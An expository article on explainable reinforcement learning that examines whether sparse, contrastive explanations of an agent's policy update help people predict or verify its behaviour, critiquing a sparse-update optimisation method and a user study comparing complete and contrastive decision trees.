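# Can people use sparse explanations of a policy update to predict or verify an agent's behaviour?

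## Policies, updates and what "short" can mean

Explainable reinforcement learning is machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a game player, a robot or a system that recommends treatments. Developers usually change an agent after building it, by retraining it, correcting it after complaints or editing its rules, and the people who work with it then need to know what it will do differently. One way to tell them is to list only the changes. Whether people can use that list depends on what they want it for and on what counts as a short list.

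### A delivery robot before and after

Suppose a hospital robot carries parcels along a route of 20 floor squares, two of which are doorways. At any moment the robot is in some *state*, which here consists of three facts: the square it is on, whether a person is in its way, and whether its battery is low. That makes 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 states. In each state the robot takes one *action*. Its *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that gives the action in each state. The old policy has four rules, and the robot follows the first one that fits:

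1. If the battery is low, return to the charger.
2. If a person is in the way, wait.
3. If at a doorway, flash the lights and go through.
4. Otherwise, drive on.

A *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to what happens at each step. For example, a delivery might add 30 points and each time step might subtract one. The total over a trip is the *return*, and its average over many trips is the *expected return*. If the robot meets one person per trip on average and each wait lasts four steps, the old policy has an expected return of 30 − 20 − 4 = 6. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

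An *update* replaces the old policy with a new one, through retraining, feedback or editing. In this case it changes two rules. The robot now steers round people, which takes one step, and it sounds a chime at doorways instead of flashing its lights. The expected return rises to 10.

There are two ways to describe the new policy, and Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, define both exactly. Write π(s) for the new policy's action in state s, and π₀(s) for the action of a policy the reader already knows, the *contrast policy*. A *complete explanation* is a human-readable function that returns π(s) for every state. A *contrastive explanation* returns π(s) only where π(s) differs from π₀(s), and "same as contrast" everywhere else. For the robot, the complete explanation is:

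1. If the battery is low, return to the charger.
2. If a person is in the way, steer round.
3. If at a doorway, sound the chime and go through.
4. Otherwise, drive on.

And the contrastive one:

1. If the battery is not low and a person is in the way, steer round instead of waiting.
2. If the battery is not low and the robot is at a doorway, sound the chime instead of flashing the lights.
3. Otherwise, same as before.

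Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) use a richer form of explanation in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*. It lists the changed actions in the order the agent meets them, then marks the result as better, worse or unknown on outcomes the user has picked. A nurse might pick near misses, which aren't counted in the robot's points.

### Counting the length

A *sparse* explanation is one that is short by some formal count. Assume the battery lasts the trip and that a person is in the way on one square in twenty. Then the counts come out like this:

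| Count | Complete | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 4 | 3 |
| Conditions | 3 | 4 |
| States with a stated action | 80 | 22 |
| Stated actions per trip, on average | 20 | 2.9 |

The contrastive list has fewer rules than the complete list but more conditions, because the complete list deals with the low battery once, in its first line, while the contrastive list has to exclude that case twice. If the contrastive list opened with "if the battery is low, same as before", it would have four rules and three conditions, the same as the complete list. A reader who has forgotten the old policy also needs its four rules to use the contrastive list.

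This also happens outside the toy example. Narayanan and colleagues wrote their explanations as decision trees, charts of yes-or-no questions that end in actions, called leaves. They measured a tree's size by its depth and number of leaves. A small tree had depth 3 and four or five leaves, and a large one had depth 5 and nine or ten. Among randomly generated policies, they found some whose complete tree was small and whose contrastive tree was large. The size of a single tree is also ambiguous. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that the total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path from the top of the tree to one leaf. Auditing a whole policy can therefore take much more reading than checking a single case, which only requires following one path.

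For the contrastive version, the last two rows of the table, unlike the first two, measure the update rather than its wording. Yao and colleagues use a count of this kind in a training method that caps the size of an update. Each action that differs from the old policy's choice counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the average total over a run must stay below a threshold, κ. For the robot, that total is 2.9, made up of one swerve and 1.9 chimes (two doorways, minus the occasional one with somebody standing in it). The chime rule alters only two states, compared with 20 for the swerve rule, but changes nearly twice as many actions per trip.

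Averages over runs also give little weight to changes that affect only rare situations. A change that applies only when the battery fails beside an oxygen store adds almost nothing to the expected count, because the robot is almost never in that situation. This way of counting is sensible for someone who has to live with the robot's daily habits, but arguably wrong for a safety inspector.

### What people might do with either list

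The most basic use is *simulation*, predicting what a model or agent will do in a given case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where a person sees the case and the explanation and predicts the output, from counterfactual simulation, where the person has already seen the output and must say what a changed case would have produced. For example, a person who knows that a robot steered round a visitor in the doorway might be asked what it would have done had nobody been there. Predicting a whole course of behaviour requires more, such as estimating how long the trip will take or identifying the agent's goal.

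*Verification* is judging whether an agent meets a stated expectation, such as never passing within a metre of a patient or being better than its predecessor. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for checking whether a recommendation agrees with the explanation, which a person can do without judging whether the recommendation is good. Finally, somebody must decide whether to rely on the robot to deliver the insulin or carry it over themselves. *Trust calibration* is how well such reliance matches the agent's actual quality. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, describe two ways reliance can be miscalibrated. People may rely on a system without noticing its errors, or trust themselves and ignore its correct advice.

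A person who can do one of these may not be able to do the next. A nurse with either list can predict every swerve without knowing how wide it is, so the nurse can't check the one-metre expectation. The rise in expected return from 6 to 10 doesn't establish that the update is an improvement, because the points ignore patients woken by the chime. Deciding whether to rely on the robot requires comparing it with the porters, and no description of the robot includes how often they lose parcels.

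Experiments have found the same gaps, though they tested explanations of single models and agents, not of updates. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to name an agent's goal from an explanation. People who read a plain description of the agent's next action, and so had nothing to simulate, named the right goal 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People who watched a video of the agent's decisions in a similar situation from its training were right 53.0% of the time.

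Being better at simulating a model does not make people better at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight features, and its formula was either shown or hidden. People who saw the two-feature formula simulated the model best, but they followed its predictions no more closely than others did when doing so would have helped. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting large errors on odd apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers pointed out the oddity on screen, so the likely cause is too much information. Picking the better of two models, which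 is close to judging an update, may be another separate skill, since *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affects it.

### Keeping score

An accuracy figure means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, people did best at detecting errors, but those questions were easier to guess because they had two possible answers, while the simulation and counterfactual questions had four or more. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation.

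Even that is too lenient for a sparse update unless the group knows the old policy. Someone who remembers the robot's old rules and assumes nothing has changed will be right on 17.1 of 20 steps, or about 86%. If an experiment drew its questions from ordinary trips, participants could score well without reading the explanation. The questions need to oversample the changed states and include enough unchanged ones to catch people who now expect changes everywhere.

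Response time is easy to record but, as Gyevnar and Towers warn, very noisy. It matters most when everyone's accuracy is high. Lage and colleagues and Narayanan and colleagues both told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, which tends to make any difference between explanations show up in response time. Response time also depends on how much work a question requires. In the group-recommendation study, counterfactual questions took 112 to 114 seconds on average and simulation questions took 48 to 59, probably because the counterfactual questions required several simulations in a row.

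Reliance should be measured separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recorded how far people's estimates were from the model's and, in one experiment, how far people moved towards the model's prediction after seeing it. Other studies record whether people delegate the task to the agent. A high delegation rate is good only if people delegate when the agent is the better choice and keep the task when it is not.

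Researchers also ask people to rate how hard a question was, how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how well they understand the agent. These ratings are informative about burden and willingness to use a system, but they are weak evidence of understanding. The best demonstration is *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 200 people predicted a simulated AI's choice between two classes from a chart with highlighted regions. The study controlled how much the highlights overlapped with the region that determined the AI's choice. With full overlap, people predicted 69% of choices correctly, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, they predicted 52.5% correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, yet 37% still agreed. Accurate prediction did not guarantee insight either. Of the 23 people with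 full overlap who got at least 16 of 20 cases right, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used, though some of the others may have lacked the words to describe it.

Towers and colleagues found much the same with agents. People rated their understanding from the next-action description at 3.50 out of 5 and from the training video at 3.56, despite the large difference in accuracy. Psychologists call a general version of this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original experiments, in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood objects such as zippers and can openers. People rated themselves lower after trying to write out how a few of the objects work. A short explanation that feels clear could well strengthen this illusion, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier work in which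 highly comprehensible explanations still led to wrong interpretations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that added explanations raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people, but this result therefore leaves open whether they could predict anything better.

People can prefer the explanation that helps them less. Buçinca and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI. People caught more of its errors when it showed similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the version that listed ingredients. In a separate experiment, where people only had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred the version that showed similar meals.

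### Why short might still be right

The case for sparse explanations starts from the limits of memory. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives the usual account, in which people were first estimated to hold seven chunks of information in mind, give or take two, and the estimate was later revised to four, give or take one. A chunk is whatever a person treats as a unit, so CIAFBINSA is nine chunks to someone who reads it as separate letters and three to someone who recognises the agencies. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, argue that part of the continuing disagreement over the number comes from whether one counts only the items held or also the operations performed on them. By any of these estimates, nobody could hold a policy with forty rules in mind, but they might manage an update with two changes.

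The memory limit applies to what a reader must combine at one time, not to the length of a printed list. A contrastive explanation adds a demand of its own, because "same as before" requires the reader to recall a rule that is not on the page. If mental operations also take up capacity, this recall may use some of it. Lage and colleagues also found that some kinds of length slow readers far more than others, so capping the wrong kind may help little.

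The other arguments concern what the reader already knows. A person who has worked beside the robot for a year gains nothing from reading again that it drives on when the way is clear, and the repetition may make the two lines that matter harder to find. People also explain things to each other by contrast, saying why one thing happened instead of what was expected. Yao and colleagues add a practical reason, that people often want the largest benefit for the smallest change to their routine. These arguments all assume that the old and new policies are mostly alike. If an update alters nearly everything, a list of differences is as long as a full description and harder to use. Better wording won't fix that, so Yao and colleagues propose constraining the update itself.

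## A method that keeps an update describable in a few changes

Yao and colleagues presented a two-part method at a 2022 workshop on machine learning in healthcare. A generator describes how a new policy differs from an old one. An optimiser searches for a new policy that gets more reward than the old one but rarely departs from it. Capping departures is meant to keep the description short, but it may not always do so, because the cap and the description only partly count the same things.

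### Where two policies part

The generator first looks for *diverging states*. A state is diverging if it passes both parts of a test:

1. The policies' most likely actions differ, or the policies choose them with clearly different probabilities.
2. The most likely next states differ, or the agent reaches them with clearly different probabilities.

"Clearly" means by more than a threshold that the developer sets. Yao and colleagues call the test a heuristic and defend it by arguing that real policies are often nearly deterministic. However, the test ignores rare events. Suppose the hospital robot reaches the next square 99% of the time whether it steers left or right, but in the other 1% it hits a wall if it steers left and falls down a staircase if it steers right. A switch from left to right fails the second part of the test, so the generator would leave out the change that a safety inspector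 would most want to read about.

In a large or continuous environment, nobody can test every state. The generator therefore follows the agent until it reaches a diverging state, then continues along two paths, one for each policy. It splits each path again at the next diverging state. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of splits, so the developer sets a limit. Yao and colleagues report that a small limit is often enough to find sufficient diverging states. The comparison excludes states that neither policy reaches.

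### From states to sentences

The search can return thousands of states. Each is labelled 0 if it is not diverging, and otherwise with a pair of actions, such as steering round instead of waiting. A rule learner, Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation, then looks for short conditions that separate the labels. It can only tell two classes apart, so Yao and colleagues apply it repeatedly, each time separating the smallest remaining group from the rest and setting it aside. The resulting conditions define *regions*, such as "person in the way, battery not low". If a condition misclassifies a state, a reader who trusts it will mispredict the action there.

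For each outcome the user has picked, the generator then compares an estimate for the old policy with a confidence interval for the new one. Suppose the old robot has 2.0 near misses a week. If the interval for the new robot runs from 0.8 to 1.6, the explanation lists fewer near misses. If it runs from 0.8 to 2.4, the difference is listed as "unknown", which may only mean there are too few records. The interval matters most when developers have data only from the old policy, as with patient records. In that case, Yao and colleagues learn a model of the environment from the data and use resampling to see how much the estimates vary. They assume the estimates have little bias, and if the model is wrong, the interval doesn't account for the error.

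Finally, the generator runs the new policy from many starting states. For each start, it records which diverging regions the agent passes through, in order, and how the outcomes change. A second rule learner groups starts with the same path and outcomes. Each group gets one sentence that names the start, lists the changed actions in order, and ends with the outcomes of the whole series.

### Eleven states, seven lines

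Yao and colleagues demonstrate this on a made-up environment with eleven states, s0 to s10, and two actions, 0 and 1. The new policy takes a different action in three states. It takes action 1 instead of 0 in s1 and s5, which adds one step to the trip but leads through a state the user wants the agent to visit. It also switches actions in s0, but both actions lead to the same next state, so s0 fails the second part of the test.

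The generator produces seven lines from the two states where the policies diverge. Two lines cover starts in s0 and s1, from which the agent passes through both s1 and s5. Four lines with identical content cover starts in s2 to s5, from which the agent meets only the change in s5. The last line covers s6 to s10, where the policies act the same. Grouping the starts fully would have left three lines. To predict actions, a reader needs little more than "in s1 and s5, take action 1 instead of 0". The longer text mainly helps a reader see what lies ahead from a given start.

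None of the seven lines includes the new action in s0, even though the first line starts in s0 and continues to s1. Someone who knows the old policy would therefore predict the old action in s0 and be wrong about one of the three changed states. The mistake is harmless here because either action loses 0.001 points and leads to the same place.

This would matter more for the hospital robot. Whether it flashes its lights or sounds its chime, the robot moves through the doorway to the next square, so the generator would leave out the chime and describe only the swerve. A contrastive explanation, as Narayanan and colleagues define it, would include the chime because it covers every state where the actions differ. Adding outcomes could make the generator's explanation more misleading. If a nurse asked about patients' sleep, the generator would estimate the outcome by running the whole new policy,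 chimes included, and its estimate would show more patients waking up. The explanation would attach that result to the swerve, the only change it lists, and the nurse would read that steering round people wakes patients.

The generator could avoid this by skipping the second part of the test, but the text would then be longer. Alternatively, the developer could make noise part of the state, so that a chime and a flash lead to different next states.

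### Searching under a budget

The optimiser counts each departure from the old policy's most likely action as 1 and must keep the expected total per run within the budget κ. This makes the search a *constrained Markov decision process*, a reinforcement learning problem with a limit on a running total other than the reward. For an environment with finitely many states, Yao and colleagues write this problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

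The main unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s. With R(s, a) for the reward and C(s, a) for the cost of 0 or 1, the program maximises Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) under these conditions:

- The agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there.
- Σ x(s, a) C(s, a) is at most κ.
- Each action in each state has an on-off switch, and at most one switch per state is on.
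- x(s, a) is zero unless the switch for that action is on.

Without the switches, this would be an ordinary linear program, which is easier to solve, but the resulting policy might be random. If the budget were too small for a change, the agent might choose at random whether to make it. Yao and colleagues want one fixed action per state because such a policy is easier to interpret and carry out.

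In states that the new policy never visits, x is zero for every action, and the method leaves the choice of action arbitrary. The method doesn't penalize changes in these states, and they don't appear in the text. If somebody moves the robot to a corridor it never uses, a reader can't assume it will act as it did before the update.

### What the budget measures

With κ = 1, steering round people earns the hospital robot 4 extra points per trip and incurs a penalty of 1 point, because the robot meets one person per trip on average. The program would therefore adopt this rule everywhere and leave out the chime, which earns nothing, so the text would contain a single change.

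Each of the 20 squares has a person in the way with probability 0.05, so with half the budget the robot can steer round people on only ten squares and must wait on the other ten. The expected return falls from 10 to 8, and the explanation gets longer because it has to name the squares. Steering round people adds the same return on every square, so the program does not favour ten squares in a row over ten scattered ones. A smaller κ therefore need not imply a sparser explanation, although Yao and colleagues write that it does.

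The budget also charges for each use of a change, while a reader has to learn the change only once:

| Update | Expected changed actions per run | Changes to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, used five times in every run | 5 | 1 |
| Five rules, each used with probability 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Robot steers round people everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| Robot steers round people on ten scattered squares | 0.5 | up to 10 |
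| Robot chimes at doorways | 1.9 | 1, which the generator omits |

A budget of 2 would forbid the single rule in the top row and allow the five rules below it. This could suit someone who has to carry out the update, since one change that comes up five times a day disrupts a routine more than five changes that rarely come up. But someone who has to read and remember the update needs a budget that favours the single rule over the five.

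The eleven-state example has the same problem. Over one run from each start, the agent encounters the change in s5 six times, earning 3 points each time, and the change in s1 twice, earning 1 point each time. If these were the only changes available and the budget allowed five departures over the eleven runs, the program would have to reject the change in s5, worth 18 points, and accept the one in s1, worth 2.

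The change in s0, which the text never mentions, would also use up one departure. An optimiser with few departures left would gain nothing by making it. The omission should therefore cause problems mostly when an action is itself rewarded, for example if the designer gave the robot a point for each chime.

The program already contains most of what it would need to count changes as a reader would. It could cap the number of switches that select a new action, instead of the number of times the agent takes that action. This would limit how many states change, however often the agent visits them. If the states were regions, the cap would roughly limit the number of changes in the text.

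### A trip across a square

A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so the program can't have an unknown for each. Yao and colleagues instead start with candidate policies from experts or ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. The generator compares each candidate with the old policy, and the regions where they diverge, across all the comparisons, become the states of a new, small problem. Sample runs give the probability of moving from one region to the next after each action, and the average reward along the way. The program then chooses one action per region.

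The budget now matches the text more closely, because the program selects changes for the same kind of regions that the sentences describe. However, the program can only recombine changes already in the candidates. It also treats all points in a region alike, even when the agent's entry point matters.

In the demonstration, an agent travels from the bottom left corner of a square to its right-hand edge in steps of 0.1 east, north or south. The old policy goes north until its height, y, reaches 0.2, then heads east, staying in the strip between 0.2 and 0.3 where the user wants it. Reaching the edge earns 10 points, and four patches elsewhere earn between 3 and 7.

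With no limit on the number of changes, the explanation of the best policy lists three. The agent goes north instead of east at the left end of the strip, then east instead of south in two later places. According to the paper, the agent spends less time in the strip but earns more reward. Under the rules in the paper's appendix, the old route earns about 10 points and the new one about 22, because the new route crosses patches worth 5 and 7.

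The text seems to misplace the third change, putting it where x, the distance from the left edge, is between 0.4 and 0.5. In the appendix, the old policy already goes east there and turns south only between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who knew the old policy and trusted the text would wrongly predict that the new policy goes south between 0.5 and 0.6. But they could also catch the mistake by comparing "instead of south" with the old policy, a check that a complete explanation wouldn't offer.

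With κ = 2, the agent scores fewer points but stays in the strip longer, and Yao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer this. The appendix shows how little the agent can lose by giving up a change. When it reaches the last change on the three-change route, the agent is already on the patch worth 7. Without that change, it would turn south, back into the strip, and reach the edge one step later. The change keeps it out of the strip for the rest of the trip but gains only 0.001 points. The three-change sentence doesn't show this because it gives only the outcome of the whole series. For verification, that omission is probably a more serious problem than any excess length.

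The evidence for the method comes only from these two environments. Yao and colleagues compared their optimiser with policy iteration, a standard algorithm that keeps improving a policy until no further step helps. Their optimiser found every intermediate policy between the old one and the best one, while policy iteration found some of them in the eleven-state environment and none in the square. They also compared their explanation with the output of two earlier methods and judged their own more compact and complete. They did not test whether people could use the text to predict an action or judge an update. Narayanan and colleagues, who share a senior author with them, did test contrastive descriptions on people, but not descriptions from this generator.

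### Other ways to keep a change small

Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2022) argue in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* that the short list of changed actions from Yao's method doesn't tell a doctor why two policies disagree. Their policy computes the probability of treatment from a weighted sum of measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate, and they limit changes to the weights instead. They first estimate the weights, b, that describe what doctors do now, then look for new weights, β, that maximise V(β) − λ Σ |βₖ − bₖ|, the expected reward minus a penalty on the total change in the weights. With a large enough λ, most weights stay at or very near their old values.

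The resulting update might be described as "as now, but give more weight to heart rate". That explanation is shorter than most lists of actions, but it is a worse basis for prediction, because one changed weight shifts the probability of treatment for practically every patient, and working out a particular case takes arithmetic. Weisenthal and colleagues evaluated the method with simulations and hospital records. A sequel, *Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2023), extends the method to series of decisions and estimates how uncertain the changed weights are, which at least helps a reader judge whether the data support a change. *An adaptive variance estimator for relative sparsity* (2026) refines those estimates.

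A policy that meets an average limit of κ = 1 can still make ten changes in one run out of ten. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, instead allow at most k changed actions in every possible run. They use this limit to explain past outcomes, for example by finding which few treatment decisions could have improved a patient's outcome. They add a counter of changes to the state and work backwards from the last step. At each step, they compare keeping the original action with switching to the best alternative and having one fewer change left.

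*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses the same kind of counter but requires the improvement to hold under every model of the environment that fits the data. In one example, an agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most runs, and changing two would have brought it to its goal in over 60% of runs.

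A strict cap on the number of changes suits the explanation of a single past run. If the cap were used to limit an update, the agent's action would depend on how many changes it had already made, so a person who saw only the current state couldn't predict it.

Another method penalises distance from the old policy instead of counting changes. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) uses such a penalty to find the smallest change that reaches a chosen return. The penalty can favour small shifts in many states, which can't be described in a short list. *BXRL* (2026) adds that several equally small changes may reach the same return, and the search may find any of them. Yao's program has the same weakness when changes tie, as with the robot's ten squares.

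### Short lists in intensive care

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), again with Doshi-Velez as senior author, came closest to a human evaluation in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, a study of low blood pressure in intensive care. From 102,844 hourly records, they kept only situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently, and grouped these into 19 *decision regions*. In each region, their policy recommends no treatment, fluids, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, or fluids and drugs together. Everywhere else, it follows usual practice.

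In response to clinicians' comments on several versions, the researchers added measurements and restricted the policy to patients with very low pressure. The inspection also turned up recommendations that needed a second look. Two of the three versions of the policy advised no treatment in the two regions with the most severe cases, possibly because treatment had made little difference to such patients in the records. A doctor can spot this much more easily in a list of 19 regions than in 100,000 records.

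This is verification of a kind, but Zhang and colleagues ran no controlled test. They didn't compare the list with a longer description or count the bad recommendations that clinicians missed. They also read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy's advice, but found no reasons for specific actions. So the list could show where the policy and the doctor disagreed, but the researchers couldn't tell from the records who was right. Such a list is also harder to read as an update because "usual practice" is an average over many doctors, and an individual doctor knows their own policy rather than that average.

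The algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) recommends an action only if the records contain at least N examples of it in the same situation and its estimated results are at least as good as those of current practice. Otherwise it returns "defer", and the doctor carries on as usual. On intensive care data with N = 50, it deferred more than 95% of the time. For environments with finitely many states, Sharma and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse than current practice the new policy is likely to be, which gives some assurance about the update even if nobody understands it. Quadrupling N roughly halves that limit.

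The paper states that physicians can review so few changes much faster, but it did not test this with physicians. The remaining recommendations also don't come as a list. In the intensive care version, the algorithm looks up similar past patients each time and compares their outcomes. A doctor could therefore review each recommendation as it appeared, but would have no rule for predicting the next one.

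## A test of descriptions that say only what changed

Narayanan and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can predict an agent's actions from a list of changes. In their experiment, presented as a poster at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, each participant made some predictions from complete explanations and others from contrastive ones. The researchers varied the size of both kinds of explanation.

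### Alice and Bob

The test used a maze of 20 by 20 squares, some of them blocked. At each step a player moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Participants first learned the policy of a player named Alice, who goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if a blocked square is in her way. They then predicted the moves of another player, Bob. Alice's policy was the contrast policy, and participants had to remember it.

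The researchers randomly generated a different policy for Bob in each question and trained a complete and a contrastive decision tree on each policy. The contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice" where Bob and Alice agreed. The researchers kept only policies for which both trees were at least 99% accurate, so people's mistakes were almost certainly not caused by errors in the trees.

Each tree was either small (depth 3) or large (depth 5), which gave four pairings of a complete tree with a contrastive one. The researchers found two policies for each pairing. Every participant answered eight questions, one for each kind of tree in each pairing, and never saw the same policy twice. For each question, they saw Bob's position on the map and chose one of the five actions. They then rated the difficulty from 1 to 5 and learned whether they had been right.

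The researchers recruited 87 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They excluded 36 for failing practice questions twice, which left 51. Participants also practised Alice's rule until they got five questions about it right. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 50 of the 51 (98%) could still apply it.

### One prediction, two trees

An invented Bob shows what each tree demands of a reader. Suppose he goes right if his horizontal position is below 6. If it is 15 or more and his vertical position is below 5, he goes left. Otherwise he moves like Alice. His contrastive tree has four leaves:

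1. Is the horizontal position below 6? If so, go right.
2. If not, is it below 15? If so, same as Alice.
3. If not, is the vertical position below 5? If so, go left. If not, same as Alice.

A complete tree can start with the same three questions, but it must state Alice's rule in full wherever the contrastive tree has "same as Alice". That takes two more questions each time, one about the vertical position and one about whether the next square is blocked. The complete tree has ten leaves and a depth of 5, so this pair has a small contrastive tree and a large complete one.

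If Bob is at horizontal position 17 and vertical position 12, with a free square below him, a reader using the complete tree answers "no" five times and arrives at "down". With the contrastive tree, the reader answers "no" three times and arrives at "same as Alice", then has to remember the other two questions because the tree doesn't show them. The prediction takes five steps with either tree.

If Bob is at vertical position 3 instead, both trees give "left" after three questions. So for this Bob, the contrastive tree never shortens the reasoning and only spares the reader from having to skip leaves that don't apply.

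The actual experiment gave contrastive trees a somewhat better chance. It only used squares whose path through the tree was at most one question shorter than the longest path, so people read two or three questions in a small contrastive tree and four or five in the large complete tree paired with it. For one of the two policies in each pairing, the contrastive path ended in "same as Alice", and having to recall her rule cancelled most of the benefit of the shorter path. For the other policy, the path ended in an action, so the reader finished about two questions sooner.

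### Times, ratings and accuracy

The main result concerned response time, which the researchers measured relative to each person's average. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the kind of tree had no effect. Because the researchers ran 16 tests, most had to meet a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
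|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete (p = 0.004) | Complete (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 84% | 92% |

Whenever the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive one, people were significantly faster with the complete tree, found it significantly easier, or both. The clearest difference in time was when both trees were large. The paper's main text gives a p-value of 0.0074 for this difference, but the appendix gives 0.000074, which fits the test statistic (t = −4.33). The paper doesn't report how many seconds faster people were, but dividing t by the square root of the number of people gives a difference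 of about 0.6 standard deviations for two large trees and 0.3 for two small ones.

None of the differences in accuracy were significant. People did better with the complete tree in three of the four pairings, by 6 to 11 percentage points.

At the end, participants also compared the two kinds of tree directly. The appendix lists only a test statistic for this comparison, 18.84, which matches a 41 to 10 split among 51 people. The majority presumably chose complete trees, because the paper concludes that people often preferred them.

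### The short list against the long description

The case for sparse explanations depends mostly on the last row of the table, where the contrastive tree had about half as many leaves as the complete one. People were no faster with the contrastive tree, but they got 46 of 50 questions right, compared with 42 of 50 with the complete tree. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that complete explanations are "no worse" even when they are larger.

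The accuracy results are too weak to support that. Only eight people answered just one of the two questions correctly, six with the contrastive tree and two with the complete one. Even a split of seven to one would have given a p-value of 0.07, so the difference could have been significant only if all eight had been right with the same tree. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 points in favour of the complete tree to 19 points in favour of the contrastive one. If the true advantage of the contrastive tree were 15 points, an experiment of this size could easily have missed it.

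The result for response time is more informative, with an interval from about 0.2 standard deviations in favour of the complete tree to 0.3 in favour of the contrastive one. The contrastive tree is therefore unlikely to slow people down by as much as the difference between two large trees, or to save them much time.

To show that two explanations are about equally good, researchers need to decide in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, and recruit enough participants for the whole interval for the difference to fall within that margin. With about 50 people answering one question per tree in each pairing, this experiment had no real chance of showing that the explanations were about equal in accuracy.

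### The cost of recalling the old policy

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrastive trees may do worse because people have to keep Alice's rule in mind. Nearly everyone passed the memory check, so forgetting can't be the main problem, but remembering the rule and applying it while reading a tree may still take effort.

The appendix contains three more relevant tests, which the paper doesn't discuss. One, labelled "contrast reference impact", has a p-value of 0.60. The paper doesn't define the label, but the test may compare questions that ended in "same as Alice" with questions that ended in an action. If so, there is no sign that the recall step itself slowed people down. The effort might instead be spread over all the contrastive questions, because readers have to keep Alice's rule in mind before they know whether they will need it.

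The other two tests compare small trees with large ones, presumably on response time. The difference was significant for contrastive trees (p = 0.000004) but not for complete trees (p = 0.048, against a corrected threshold of 0.022). This fits the idea that a long tree is harder to follow while keeping a second rule in mind. However, the small and large trees described different policies, which may account for some of the difference.

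If recall is the problem, printing the old policy next to the list of changes could help. The experiment did not test this. Including the old policy would have added only a few lines in the maze, but if the old policy were complicated, the contrastive explanation would lose much of the brevity that made it attractive.

### Which side the set-up favoured

The experiment favoured the contrastive trees in some ways, because Alice's rule takes only two sentences and participants had practised it minutes earlier. In practice, an old policy is usually much more complicated, and its users may never have seen it written down. They may not know it well from experience either, since participants in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) couldn't reliably tell an older model from a newer, more accurate one. But a nurse who has worked beside a robot for a year may recall how it behaves more easily than participants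 recalled Alice's rule.

Other features favoured the complete trees. Even the large ones fitted on a screen, because the researchers chose sizes that people could manage. Narayanan and colleagues expect much larger complete trees to be difficult to understand, which would favour contrastive trees. The random policies may matter too, since nobody had trained Bob to resemble Alice. A method that limits departures from the old policy, such as Yao and colleagues' method, might produce contrastive trees with only two or three leaves.

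I think the choice of task was an even bigger advantage for the complete trees.

Participants had to say what Bob would do, but were not asked where he would differ from Alice. People often want to know where behaviour has changed after a real update. The contrastive tree shows this directly, whereas a reader of the complete tree has to work out Alice's move as well as Bob's and compare the two.

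The experiment also did not involve an update. Alice and Bob were just two players, and participants had not built routines around Alice that Bob then disrupted. Participants also never judged whether Bob played better than Alice. The results therefore concern simulating single steps and leave questions of verification and trust open.

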